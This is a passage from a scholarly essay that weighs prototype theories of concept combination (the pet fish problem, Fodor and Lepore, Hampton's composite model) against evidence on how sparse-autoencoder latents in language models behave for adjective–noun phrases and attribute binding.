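
c(x, not A) = 1 − c(x, A)

The minimum is a sensible choice for "and", since it should never be truer that something is both a pet and a fish than that it is a fish. But suppose, with invented numbers, that a guppy scores 0.4 as a pet, 0.5 as a fish and 0.9 as a pet fish:

| Rule | Calculation | Guppy as a pet fish |
|---|---|---|
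| Minimum | min(0.4, 0.5) | 0.4 |
| Product | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | (0.4 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.45 |

Combining the scores differently would not help. The minimum and the product of two such scores are never greater than the smaller score, and any weighted average lies between the two. Adding the scores happens to give 0.9 here, but a dog that scored 0.9 as a pet and 0 as a fish would then be just as good a pet fish as the guppy.

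Osherson and Smith showed in 1982 that no formula can work out how well something fits a combined concept from its scores on the parts alone. Their example was a shape halfway between a circle and a square. Suppose it scores 0.5 as a circle, 0.5 as a square and 0.6 as something round. Any formula that uses only these scores must rate it equally as a "round circle" and a "round square", because the inputs are 0.6 and 0.5 in both cases. But the shape is clearly a better round square than a round circle. To get this right, one has to know what circles and squares are like, and the scores don't contain that information.

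The fuzzy rules also allow an object to partly satisfy a contradiction. If something is an apple to degree 0.5, it is a non-apple to degree 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. It is therefore an "apple that is not an apple" to degree min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5, when the degree should be 0.

### Fodor and Lepore's argument

A prototype theorist can respond by combining the prototypes themselves and only then comparing the guppy with the result. Fodor and Lepore (1996), in *The red Herring and the pet fish*, argue that this fails as well. Their argument has three premises:

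1. From a limited stock of simple concepts, people can form indefinitely many complex ones, including ones they have never met before.
2. The explanation is that concepts are compositional: the content of a complex concept is fixed by its parts and how they are combined.
3. The prototype of a complex concept is not fixed by the prototypes of its parts and how they are combined.

Therefore, concepts are not prototypes.

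Philosophers call the ability in the first premise productivity. *Concept Empiricism, Content, and Compositionality* (Rice, 2013) gives the example that anyone who has the concepts "brown" and "cow" can think of a brown cow, and can then go on to think of a large brown cow. Thought is also systematic, meaning that someone who can think about red cars and blue planes can also think about blue cars and red planes. If concepts are compositional, neither ability is surprising.

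Fodor and Lepore argue that prototypes fail to combine in the most trivial cases, in reply to Osherson and Smith, who had come to think that this happens mainly in rather exotic ones. They consider it "as near to certain as anything in cognitive science ever gets" that concepts do not have a statistical structure. They add that many complex concepts, such as "non-cat", have no prototype at all.

Hampton and Jönsson reply that psychologists never claimed that every concept has a prototype, and that a mathematical theorem does seem a better example of "not a cat" than a dog. They also suggest that "not a cat" acquires typical attributes in a context, such as a discussion of pets or Christmas presents. But people understand "not a cat" without any such context, so at least part of their understanding of combined concepts must come from something other than a prototype.

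### Separating membership from typicality

Osherson and Smith's own solution was to split a concept into two parts. A core determines what belongs to the category, and an identification procedure, which may well be a prototype, helps people recognise members quickly and produces their typicality judgements. Only the cores have to combine. A guppy is a pet fish because it is a pet and a fish, and it can be more typical as a pet fish than as a pet or as a fish without contradiction.

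Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Review of Jerry A. Fodor's Concepts Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong*, defend this kind of view. They point out that Fodor assumes a complex concept must get its content in the same way as its parts, although his own theory breaks that rule. According to Fodor, "dog" refers to dogs because dogs reliably cause people to think "dog", but "dog owner" gets its reference from its parts and their arrangement, not from dog owners reliably causing people to think "dog owner". A prototype theorist could equally say that prototypes determine what "pet" and "fish" refer to, and that "pet fish" refers to whatever is both, so the phrase would not need a prototype of its own.

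The core still needs explaining. If it is a definition, we are back to the old difficulty of finding definitions. If it is an atom with no internal structure, as Laurence and Margolis suspect, then Fodor was right about the part of a concept that combines with other concepts.

Evidence suggests that people's judgements of membership, and not only of typicality, depart from logic. In an experiment that James Hampton published in 1988, 36 people judged whether each of 43 activities was a sport and whether it was a game. Four weeks later they judged which were sports that are games, or games that are sports. They now placed in both categories 54% of the sports they had said were not games, and 25% of the games they had said were not sports. They left out only 11% of the activities they had originally placed in both. Random changes of mind would not obviously produce such a lopsided pattern.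 A defender of cores can say that people were using their identification procedures even for questions about membership, but then the core has less influence on actual judgements than the theory seemed to imply.

Hampton and Jönsson report that membership in the two separate categories predicted 90–95% of the variation in membership of the combined one. This does not establish a universal rule for combining the scores, because the weight on each score depended on the concepts. In most pairs one concept dominated the other, and the concept in the relative clause ("that are also games") had more weight than the one before it.

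### Changing the noun's prototype

Smith, Osherson and colleagues (1988), in *Combining Prototypes*, worked out a way to build a new prototype for phrases such as "red apple". They divide a noun's prototype into dimensions, such as colour and shape. Each dimension has a weight, and each attribute on it has a number of votes, which reflect how often the attribute occurs and how noticeable it is. A thing's score on a dimension is

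weight × (shared votes − votes only in the prototype − votes only in the thing)

Their illustration compares the prototype of an apple with a typical red apple:

| Dimension | Weight | Prototype | Red apple | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | red 25, green 5 | red 30 | 1 × (25 − 5 − 5) = 15 |
| Shape | 0.5 | round 15, other 5 | round 20 | 0.5 × (15 − 5 − 5) = 2.5 |
| Texture | 0.25 | smooth 25, rough 5 | smooth 30 | 0.25 × (25 − 5 − 5) = 3.75 |
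| Total | | | | 21.25 |

The adjective "red" moves all 30 colour votes to red and increases the weight of colour, to 2 in this example. The apple now scores 2 × 30 = 60 for colour and 66.25 in total, so it fits "red apple" better than "apple". A brown apple scores −53.75 as an apple and 66.25 as a brown apple, a gain of 120 points compared with the red apple's 45. This agrees with an earlier finding that the improvement is larger when the adjective is unusual for the noun.

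To test the model on real categories, Smith and colleagues had students list the properties of 15 fruits and 15 vegetables and used the lists to set its votes and weights. Another 30 students rated how typical the items were of phrases such as "round vegetable". The model's predictions correlated with the ratings at about 0.70 on average, and at 0.88 for phrases about vegetables. For "long fruit" the correlation was only 0.11, which the researchers attribute to the lack of long fruits on their list.

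If all phrases worked like this, Fodor and Lepore's third premise would be false, because the new prototype would depend only on the adjective, the noun and a general procedure. But Smith and colleagues acknowledge many exceptions. "Fake" in "fake apple" changes far more than one dimension. People also judge small spoons more typical than large ones, but the preference reverses for wooden spoons, although "wooden" has no obvious connection with size. Smith and colleagues reply that wooden spoons are familiar, so people may simply remember that they tend to be large.

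Memory is a less plausible explanation for phrases nobody has heard before. In *Prototypes as Compositional Components of Concepts*, Del Pinal describes a 2000 study in which Johnson and Keil asked some people to list attributes of an arctic bicycle and a hospital bicycle, and others to list attributes for the separate words. Most of the attributes typical of the new phrases were not typical of either word. An arctic bicycle had spiked tyres, which no adjustment to the votes for "bicycle" would supply, and a hospital bicycle had meters and dials. People had evidently worked out what such a bicycle would need from what they knew about ice and hospitals.

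### Adjusting the modifier to the noun

In *Prototype theory and compositionality*, Kamp and Partee (1995) blame fuzzy logic for many of the problems Osherson and Smith raised. They replace it with supervaluation, which evaluates a sentence under every permissible way of drawing a sharp line between apples and everything else. Each line puts a borderline apple on exactly one side, so "It is an apple that is not an apple" is false wherever the line is drawn, and supervaluation therefore counts it as false.

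That leaves Osherson and Smith's example of a striped apple, which is a better example of "striped apple" than of "apple". Kamp and Partee suggest that people interpret an adjective relative to its noun, as when a tall eight-year-old is tall for an eight-year-old. Krifka gives their formula for this recalibration:

c(x, A for an N) = (c(x, A) − low) / (high − low)

Here "low" and "high" are the lowest and highest degrees to which any N is A. If eight-year-olds range from 0 to 0.5 in tallness, a child who is tall to degree 0.4 is tall for an eight-year-old to degree 0.8. If basketball players range from 0.8 to 1, a player who is tall to degree 0.9 is tall for a basketball player only to degree 0.5.

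The same recalibration raises the guppy's score. Suppose that fish range from 0 to 0.4 as pets and the guppy scores 0.4, the highest of any fish. Its recalibrated score is then 0.4 / 0.4 = 1. However, the formula treats "fish" as a sharp category, so it ignores how typical a fish the guppy is. Osherson and Smith objected in 1997 that this can't be right in general, because if one striped apple is less typical as an apple than another, it should also be less typical as a striped apple. Using the minimum rule to include the guppy's score as a fish, which is 0.5, would lower its combined score to 0.5.

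Fodor raises a deeper objection in *104 prototypes and compositionality* (2008), a reposted passage on recalibration. To judge what counts as a typical red for a fire engine, one has to know how fire engines are painted, and neither "red" nor "fire engine" contains that information. People also have to understand that "striped apple" is about apples before they know which things to compare, so recalibration relies on the ability to combine concepts and cannot explain it. Recalibration may still give the right typicality judgements, but they would depend on facts about the world as well as on the two concepts.

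### Letting general knowledge in

Hampton accepts that dependence. *On prototypes as defaults* (Jönsson and Hampton, 2007) describes his composite prototype model for phrases such as "a pet that is also a fish". The model pools the attributes of both concepts and keeps any that are necessary for either, such as having gills. It averages the weights of the others, counting an attribute as 0 for a concept that lacks it, and drops those whose average is low. A check against general knowledge then removes conflicts, and remembered examples can add new attributes.

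Suppose that "cuddly" has a weight of 8 for pets and 0 for fish. Averaging reduces it to 4, and the check then removes it because it conflicts with being cold and slimy. The guppy no longer loses points for not being cuddly, and it gains some if people remember that pet fish live in tanks. It can therefore match the composite better than it matches the prototype of either "pet" or "fish".

The model also explains the mistakes about sports and games. In a simplified case, two concepts have three attributes each, and an item needs two of a concept's attributes to belong to it. The composite has six attributes, so it would be natural to require four. An item with all three attributes of the first concept and one of the second then belongs to the combination but not to the second concept. Neither the fuzzy minimum nor a strictly logical combination of cores allows this.

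Hampton and Jönsson thus accept that prototypes are not compositional and reject the premise that productivity requires compositionality. They argue that rules that can be applied repeatedly to their own outputs are enough for productivity, and that such rules can draw on general knowledge. This seems right, if incomplete. A cook can make endless new dishes from a few ingredients even if every step depends on what the cook knows about the diners.

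But on this explanation, two people with the same concepts of "brown" and "cow" may have different prototypes of a brown cow. If one of them believes that brown cows are dangerous, danger becomes part of that person's prototype. That is a drawback if, as Rice argues, people's concepts need to be similar enough to explain how they understand each other. Hampton and Jönsson also admit that nobody could list everything that experience adds to a complex prototype. They have tested regularities in how prototypes combine, but the model cannot predict the whole content of a new prototype from its parts.

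The philosopher Jesse Prinz gives composition a smaller role. On Rice's account of his theory, a person who hears "pet fish" first searches memory for a suitable representation. Only if this fails does the person combine the usual representations of the two words, as when someone understands "purple apple" by replacing "red" with "purple" in the representation of "apple". The person then uses background knowledge to fill gaps and remove inconsistencies, for example by inferring that an apartment dog is quiet. For Prinz, people rely on composition alone only when they lack relevant knowledge.

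A fallback may be enough to explain productivity, which concerns what people can think, not how they usually think it. It fits less well with systematicity. Rice argues that someone who has a complex concept must usually have its parts available to rearrange, since a person who can think of Mary eating a fish can also think of a fish eating Mary. Retrieving a representation of pet fish whole from memory doesn't guarantee that "pet" and "fish" are available in this way.

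Del Pinal tries to keep both prototypes and strict composition. On his view, prototypes include information about function and origin as well as appearance. Context can influence which of this information a word contributes, but after that, general beliefs have no further effect on how the words combine. He argues that this makes phrases easier to interpret than if any belief could intervene at any point. But his view needs a limit on what context can select. If "bicycle" can contribute whatever is needed for the Arctic, then the knowledge that Hampton adds during combination is still being used, only at an earlier stage.

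The dispute affects what would count as a failure of composition in a language model. A latent that is active for "pet fish" but not for "pet" or "fish" alone might reflect knowledge about aquariums that the model added after combining the two words correctly.

### Do phrases inherit typical attributes?

If people build the prototype of a phrase from that of its noun, we might expect them to carry over every typical attribute that the modifier doesn't affect. They would then assume that uncomfortable sofas have backrests, just as sofas do. Connolly, Fodor and colleagues (2007), in *Why stereotypes don't even make good defaults*, tested this by asking people how likely sentences were to be true. Different groups rated different versions of a sentence, such as "Penguins live in cold climates" and "Solitary penguins live in cold climates". Ratings were lower with a typical modifier ("flightless"),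 an atypical one ("solitary") or two atypical ones ("solitary migrant") than with no modifier. Connolly and colleagues concluded that people do not simply carry over the stereotype. They think people combine the concepts without changing them, then use general knowledge to judge what the resulting things are like.

Jönsson and Hampton repeated the comparison but showed each person both versions and asked which was more likely, or whether they were equally likely. "Equally likely" was the most common answer in every condition:

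| Modifier | Judged equally likely |
|---|---|
| Typical | 69% |
| One atypical | 61% |
| Two atypical | 60% |

When people did prefer the sentence without a modifier, they mostly said it was a more sensible thing to say or gave a reason from general knowledge, such as that unripe peaches are less juicy. Jönsson and Hampton estimate that fewer than one in ten comparisons showed a drop in confidence that neither explanation covered.

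The two methods probably err in opposite directions. People who see both sentences together may answer "equally likely" to be consistent, while people who see only "Flightless penguins live in cold climates" may rate it lower because it is an odd thing to say. That oddness would explain why even typical modifiers lowered ratings in the original experiment.

A drop in judged likelihood would not refute prototype models. In Hampton's model, an attribute that the modifier lacks loses half its weight unless it is necessary. In the model of Smith and colleagues, giving one dimension more weight leaves relatively less for the rest. Jönsson and Hampton add that neither model directly predicts how likely people will judge a sentence to be. In another experiment, they found that attributes rated higher for the noun also tended to be rated higher for the modified phrase, with correlations of 0.41 for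 one atypical modifier and 0.45 for two. The noun's prototype therefore seems to matter, although these correlations leave about four fifths of the variation unexplained.

In their most striking result, people who expressed a preference tended to find "All strawberries have seeds" more likely than "All Lithuanian strawberries have seeds". This is a logical mistake, since Lithuanian strawberries are strawberries. It is easier to explain if people judge such sentences by similarity to a prototype than if they use only the logical relation between the two groups. But the people who made the mistake presumably still understood "Lithuanian strawberries" to mean strawberries from Lithuania, so they had combined the two concepts correctly.

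### What prototypes can still do

Even if Fodor is right about what combines, people may still have prototypes and use them constantly. Laurence and Margolis argue that prototypes are so important in sorting, learning, memory and inference that any adequate theory of concepts must include them, whether or not they determine what a concept refers to. Hampton notes that Fodor's view is compatible with people having prototypes. A concept could apply to a definite class of things in the world, while a person's understanding of that class consists largely of what its typical members are like.

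Hampton and Jönsson think people can combine the same prototypes in two ways, either by merging their attributes or by joining them with a logical "and" that leaves each unchanged. Someone might classify chess as a sport that is also a game but deny that it is a sport, then notice the contradiction and correct it when the two statements are side by side. Merging would explain the original judgements, and the logical "and" would explain the correction. Fodor would say the correction reveals the real concepts. Hampton and Jönsson see no need for a second kind of concept, but they too need a way of combining "sport" and "game" that does not depend on what typical sports and games are like.

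## Do the units active for a phrase combine those of its words?

The simplest rule for combining signatures is to pool them. If one set of latents is active for "yellow" and another for "shovel", both sets should be active for "yellow shovel". This rule uses only the two signatures, so its success would be strong evidence against the prediction that no such fixed rule exists. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested half of the rule, that the noun's latents stay active, and found that adding an adjective often turns off a large share of them.

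### The adjective experiment

A shovel does not become less of a shovel by being yellow. Bolik and colleagues therefore expected the latents for "shovel" to stay on next to "yellow", with the latents for "yellow" joining them. Writing S(t) for the signature of a text t,

S(yellow shovel) ≈ S(yellow) ∪ S(shovel)

where ∪ stands for the union, the set of latents that are in either signature or both.

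They put together 200 sequences, each of which starts with a noun and adds up to five adjectives, mostly for things like colour, size and condition. One might go from "shovel" to "old shovel" to "old yellow shovel". Each phrase completed the sentence "This is a …", and the researchers recorded which latents were active on the noun's own tokens, whose vectors can already include information from the adjectives. The measure was

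lost-latent rate = |S(t₀) \ S(tₖ)| / |S(t₀)|

Here t₀ is the noun alone, tₖ is the noun with k adjectives, and S(t₀) \ S(tₖ) is the set of latents active for t₀ but not for tₖ. If 50 latents are active for "shovel" and 35 of them are still active for "yellow shovel", the rate is 15/50, or 30%.

The rate was usually between 20% and 60%. It rose by about 20 percentage points over the five adjectives and tended to rise with depth. In the deeper layers, a single adjective turned off around half of the noun's latents. The pattern was broadly similar in Google's Gemma 3 models (270 million to 27 billion parameters), GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

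Some SAEs cannot pass this test. If an SAE always keeps exactly 50 latents active on a token, and "yellow" adds 10 new ones, then at least 10 of the old ones must turn off, a loss of 20% regardless of what the model is doing. Bolik and colleagues point this out, and the SAEs they used for GPT-2 Small have this fixed limit. The Gemma SAEs can activate more latents on some inputs than on others, but they lost latents too.

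The experiment also lacks a baseline for how much the signature of "shovel" changes when the sentence changes but the description of the shovel doesn't, for example from "This is a shovel" to "Here is a shovel". Some of the loss may have little to do with the adjective's meaning. The largest drop usually came with the first adjective, although a second or third adds just as much to the description. Perhaps some latents respond to a noun directly after "a" and turn off when any adjective comes between the two.

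### Where the lost latents go

A latent that is off at one layer may have been on at an earlier one. To check, Bolik and colleagues took the SAE from the layer where a latent was missing and applied it to the activations of all earlier layers. In the smallest Gemma model, they found about 60% of the lost latents this way in the middle layers, and fewer in the early and late layers. Most of these latents had been active on the noun. Later tokens could have copied the information while it was still there, so a latent's absence from one layer doesn't mean the model never used it. But an SAE trained on one layer may be inaccurate on another, and a large minority of the lost latents did not appear in any earlier layer.

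The sum e · x + c determines whether a latent is on. A strongly negative sum would suggest that the adjective had pushed the activation away from the latent's direction, while a sum near zero would mean that the direction was only weakly present, if at all. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier had sums near zero on the noun. Some of them may have just missed the threshold, and a near miss counts the same as a complete disappearance in the lost-latent rate. Llama showed a broadly similar pattern, but in Mistral nearly all the sums were clearly negative, and in GPT-2 Small neither pattern was common. The losses may not all have the same mechanism.

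One candidate explanation is interference. An SAE has far more latents than the activation has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and adding the direction for "yellow" can lower the score of an unrelated latent. Bolik and colleagues simulated this by adding random mixtures of latent directions to the noun's activation. In the Gemma models, mixtures with positive weights turned off about as many latents as real adjectives did in some layers, mainly early and middle ones, whereas the losses from real adjectives grew with depth. In the other models, every kind of mixture caused heavy losses, even though real adjectives had similar effects in all the models. The researchers conclude that interference probably contributes but doesn't fully explain the losses. Even this conclusion may overstate the role of interference, because they scaled each mixture to be as long as the original activation,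 which is a drastic disturbance.

Another possible cause is absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one. Bolik and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed much the same trends as other types. However, only the Gemma models had Matryoshka SAEs, so comparing SAE types also meant comparing models.

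### When pooling works

SAEs do follow the pooling rule in an artificial setting. Bolik and colleagues gave each of up to 100 made-up concepts its own direction in a 50-dimensional space and created activations by adding up the directions of whichever concepts were on. Each concept was on 20% of the time, independently of the others. They trained SAEs on these activations, then compared the signature of two concepts together with the union of their separate signatures:

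overlap = |S(i and j) ∩ (S(i) ∪ S(j))| / |S(i and j) ∪ S(i) ∪ S(j)|

The overlap is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. It was mostly between 0.8 and 1. In a larger version, with 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 concepts, SAEs with too few latents did badly, but the overlap rose sharply once there were about as many latents as concepts.

The basic design of an SAE therefore doesn't prevent pooling. If the activation for "yellow shovel" were the sum of a yellow part and a shovel part, a wide enough SAE should be able to keep the latents for both. The losses in real models suggest that their activations are not such simple sums.

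But the artificial setting was also easy because the concepts came on independently, so the SAEs' training data included every pair of them. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) withheld some combinations from training. With three concepts, for example, the training data might pair the first with the second and the second with the third, and the test would pair the first with the third. A probe for the first concept can do well in training by partly tracking the second, but it will then fail on the new pair.

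On new combinations, SAEs had no consistent advantage over linear probes on the raw activations, although the activations contained all the information needed. Searching separately for the sparse combination of true directions that best fit each activation got about 97% of the new cases right, with as many as 10,000 concepts. The same search helped little with the directions that the SAEs had learned, because many of those directions were wrong, so the errors in this setting came entirely from the units.

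Nobody has shown that the same thing happens with "yellow shovel". Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of natural-language concepts, so they could not repeat this test on a real language model.

### How much should a phrase lose?

The pooling rule would be a bad rule for people. A peeled apple is white, although "apple" suggests red and "peeled" suggests no colour at all. Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*, distinguish three ways in which an attribute can relate to a phrase:

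| Kind of attribute | Relation to the parts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | One of the parts already has it | An apple on a toothpick is red |
| Emergent | It arises only from the combination | An apple on a toothpick is unstable |
| Cancelled | A part has it but the whole does not | A rotten apple is not crisp |

If a model has latents for colours, the one for red should turn off for "peeled apple" and the one for white should turn on. A model that pooled the signatures of "peeled" and "apple" would leave the latent for red on and the one for white off.

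Song and colleagues found most of their phrases by searching a large collection of text for comparisons, such as an economy "as unstable as an apple on a toothpick". Annotators classified 12,315 phrase attributes: 8,201 as component, 2,501 as emergent and 1,613 as cancelled. We can't use these proportions to estimate how many latents a phrase should lose, because the researchers selected candidates of each kind separately.

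"Yellow shovel" should lose far fewer of the latents active for its words than "peeled apple" does, but it should still lose some. In the model by Smith, Osherson and colleagues, "red apple" likewise loses the votes for green that "apple" had. If "shovel" weakly activates latents for grey or for metal, "yellow" could reasonably turn them off, but the lost-latent rate counts this as a failure.

A fairer test would first establish what each latent responds to. It could then count the loss of a latent for grey as correct and the loss of one for digging tools as an error. Bolik and colleagues used a language model to describe lost and surviving latents, and the descriptions of the lost ones were slightly worse at predicting when the latent was active. We can't tell from this difference whether the losses were correct.

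The experiment is therefore good evidence against pooling, but it leaves open whether some other fixed rule would work. For example, a rule might turn off the noun's latents that conflict with the adjective, keep the rest and add the adjective's latents. Researchers could test such a rule by fitting it to some of the 200 sequences and measuring how well it predicts the signatures of the others.

### Can the model combine what its latents do not?

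Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, asked language models whether a thing described by an adjective and a noun is still a thing of that kind. A yellow flower is a flower and a counterfeit dollar bill is not a dollar bill, but in many cases the answer depends on both words. A fake watch is usually still a watch. A fake crowd might be a crowd if it consists of paid actors, but probably not if it consists of painted dummies.

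For 28 such phrases, the researchers used one short context that favoured "yes" and another that favoured "no". The best models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B, did about as well as people. Almost all the models did as well on phrases that never occurred in a large sample of web text as on common ones, so they had probably not memorised the answers. People often disagree when they have no context, and Ross and colleagues compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of human ratings for 798 phrases. No model matched the human spread for more than 75% of the phrases. The models had particular trouble with unusual cases such as "homemade cat", where the adjective affects whether the noun applies, although it normally doesn't.

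Inventing phrases was harder. Song and colleagues gave six models, including OpenAI's o1, a noun and an attribute and asked for a phrase in which the attribute was emergent. "Blue apple" is a good answer for "apple" and "rare", since blue apples are rare but blue things and apples are not. The models often chose a modifier that already had the attribute. All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show the limits of current models.

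Suppose a model reliably treats a yellow shovel as a shovel while half of the latents for "shovel" are off. The model evidently doesn't need those latents to be active at that point to apply the concept. Any of them labeled "shovel" would also be a poor detector, since it would miss yellow shovels. The identity claim, that a unit is the model's concept, would be hard to defend for such a latent. The model might represent the concept in a form that the SAE splits differently in each context, or it might have identified the shovel in an earlier layer.

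This is still a supposition, because Ross and colleagues tested models' answers while Bolik and colleagues tested how latents behave, with different phrases and mostly different models. One could test it by asking a single model about the 200 sequences while recording its latents, then turning the lost latents back on by steering. If the answers stayed the same, those latents would probably not affect the model's judgement that the thing is a shovel.

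### Which colour goes with which shape

Pooling has a further drawback, which would remain even if no latent were ever lost. A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. If signatures pooled perfectly, then

{red, square} ∪ {blue, circle} = {blue, square} ∪ {red, circle}

because a set has no order and no groups within it. Connecting each attribute with the right object is known as binding, and the more closely a signature follows the pooling rule, the less it can reveal about binding.

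Language models can spread information about which properties belong to which objects over several tokens. In "The square is red. The circle is blue", a model can store each shape together with its color at the end of its sentence. A separate signature for each token then keeps the pairs apart, but a researcher who merges the signatures of the whole text loses the pairing. Models also keep track of order. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model that reads what is in boxes A, B and C can answer a question about box B by looking up the second item in the list, whatever it is. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that order is one of several signals that models use for such lookups. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found a similar scheme based on position in space in models that process images, and traced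 these models' binding errors to failures of the scheme.

A latent that represents "second in the list" would be as hard to label from its most active passages as the counter in Lewis Smith's example. But it would hold the parts of a thought together, as a theory of concepts requires.

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found that a single token can carry information about two characters at once. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, such as honesty or bravery. A probe that could learn several directions for each trait recovered both the current character's trait and the previous character's from the same activation. The two sets of directions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11 between their weights. "This character is honest" and "the previous character was honest" therefore had different directions, and a latent for the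 second could be active throughout the description of a dishonest character.

The model used the information about the previous character only for some tasks. The researchers tested this by patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. In a list where Bob came after Alice, changing what Bob's tokens encoded about Alice affected the model's answer to "Who came after Alice?". It had almost no effect on whether the model said that someone in the list was tall, even though a probe could read Alice's height from those tokens. A probe can therefore accurately read information that the model doesn't use to answer a given question.

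Models did much worse when one word in a sentence had to carry two bindings. Given "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", many models could not reliably say what Bob prepares, and Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded with the original wording too, so not all language models have this limitation.

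A model can also appear to fail at binding because of how binding is measured. Several studies concluded from linear probes that models such as CLIP, which matches images with captions, represent a picture as an unordered collection of attributes. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) argues that linear probes are not enough to establish this, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 kinds of object, and adding ten sizes makes 1,000. A linear probe may need very many dimensions to separate them all, even if the model has bound every attribute correctly.

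### Predicting errors from overlapping directions

Sometimes the model itself fails to combine what it knows. It may know who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, yet give the wrong answer when asked for the birth year of the author of *1984*. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, predict such errors from the directions of the parts alone. If a₁ to aₙ are the directions involved in a combination, their measure of interference is

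CI = the largest value, over all i, of (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summing over every j other than i

The cosine is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. Two directions with a cosine of 0.6 have an interference of 0.6/2 = 0.3. Interference is meant to reflect that a model can easily confuse two concepts if it has to represent both at once and their directions are close.

The researchers first trained small networks on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice", and found more errors on commands whose parts had higher interference. They then tested language models on two-step questions like the one about Orwell, using only those where the model could answer both steps separately. For Llama 3.2 3B, they grouped the questions by interference and found a correlation of −0.855 between interference and accuracy across the groups. Averaging over groups removes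 much of the noise, so interference predicts accuracy less reliably for individual questions than for groups. OLMo 7B and Qwen2.5 14B gave similar results.

Interference also predicted when models would fail to recall a fact in another language. Here Lu and colleagues compared the activation for the fact in English with directions typical of text in the other language. The method did better than a simple baseline for every pairing of language and model they tested except Chinese in Qwen, perhaps because Qwen was trained heavily on both English and Chinese and can recall facts in Chinese directly.

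On Fodor's view, a thinker can combine any two concepts they have. In these models, success at combining concepts depended partly on how similar the stored directions were, which has nothing to do with whether the combination makes sense, though the evidence for this is correlational. Lu and colleagues also had to subtract the average activation for each type of prompt before measuring the angles, because otherwise the angles mostly reflected the type of prompt.

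The angle between two directions is not the whole story either. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interference between two latents of an SAE as

I = ρ × π × M

where ρ is the overlap of their directions (the cosine), π is how often both are active, and M is the average product of their activities when they are. Suppose M is 4 for two pairs of latents. A pair with a large overlap of 0.5 that is active together once in 1,000 inputs has an interference of 0.5 × 0.001 × 4 = 0.002. A pair with an overlap of only 0.05 that is active together on a fifth of inputs has 0.05 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.04, which is 20 times as much. When Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs under strict constraints, the overlap between directions grew over the course of training while interference fell from its peak, because the SAEs separated mainly those latents that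 were often active together.

This is another reason for caution about the random mixtures in the adjective experiment. They combined latents regardless of whether they normally occur together, so they may have produced more interference than a real adjective would.

### Adding terms for pairs of latents

If phrases are more than the sum of their words, an SAE could include the extra part explicitly. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual way of computing the latents but change how the SAE rebuilds the activation from them:

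x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼpᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖqᵢⱼₖ

The first sum is the same as in an ordinary SAE. The second adds a vector pᵢⱼ for every pair of latents, and the third adds a vector qᵢⱼₖ for every three. λ₂ and λ₃ set the overall weight of the second and third sums, respectively. If a latent for stars has an activity of 2 and one for coffee has 3, the pair contributes 6 times its vector, but it contributes nothing if either latent is off. In one reported example, the star–coffee pair was active on "Starbucks".

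Storing a vector for each pair of 16,384 latents would be impractical, so PolySAE calculates every pair's vector from a small set of shared components. This provides a vector even for two latents that were never active together in training. The rule for combining latents is fixed, but it starts from the latents active for the phrase, not from those active for each word separately.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAEs with ordinary SAEs on four models of up to about two billion parameters. For each of several classification tasks, they measured the F1 of the most useful latent, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. PolySAEs raised the average F1 by about 8 points and reconstructed the activations about as accurately as ordinary SAEs. The gains were 11 to 12 points in GPT-2 Small but only 1 to 5 in Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the four models.

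The strength of a pair's vector had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the two latents were active together. In ordinary SAEs, the covariance of two latents had a correlation of 0.82 with that frequency. The pair vectors therefore reflect more than which latents tend to occur together. But when GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs, only 12% clearly matched the concept one would expect from combining the two latents.

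They also tried steering GPT-2 Small with pairs of latents. Adding the directions for Canada and oil led the model to complete a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL", while the corresponding directions from an ordinary SAE produced "Trans Mountain". Across 324 prompts for 27 such concepts, steering with PolySAE made the intended word more likely relative to other words in 71% of cases. The researchers added only the sum of the two directions, dᵢ + dⱼ, and left out the pair's own vector, so the result suggests that PolySAE learns better directions for individual latents but is not evidence that the model itself uses the pair terms.

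The pair terms that Koromilas and colleagues present as a way to capture binding can distinguish a combination from its parts, but they can't show which colour belongs to which shape. If the latents for red, blue, square and circle are each as active for a red square with a blue circle as for a blue square with a red circle, then so are all six pairs, and PolySAE reconstructs the same activation for both.

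## Do similarity and activation scores measure typicality or membership?

People rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though all odd numbers are equally odd. A graded score can therefore reflect how typical something is, whether it belongs to the category, or a mixture of the two. Scores computed from language models, such as the activity of a latent or the similarity between the vectors for "robin" and "bird", are also graded. The prediction about typicality was that a unit's activity would follow how typical a case is, even where typicality conflicts with membership.

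### Good and bad examples of odd numbers

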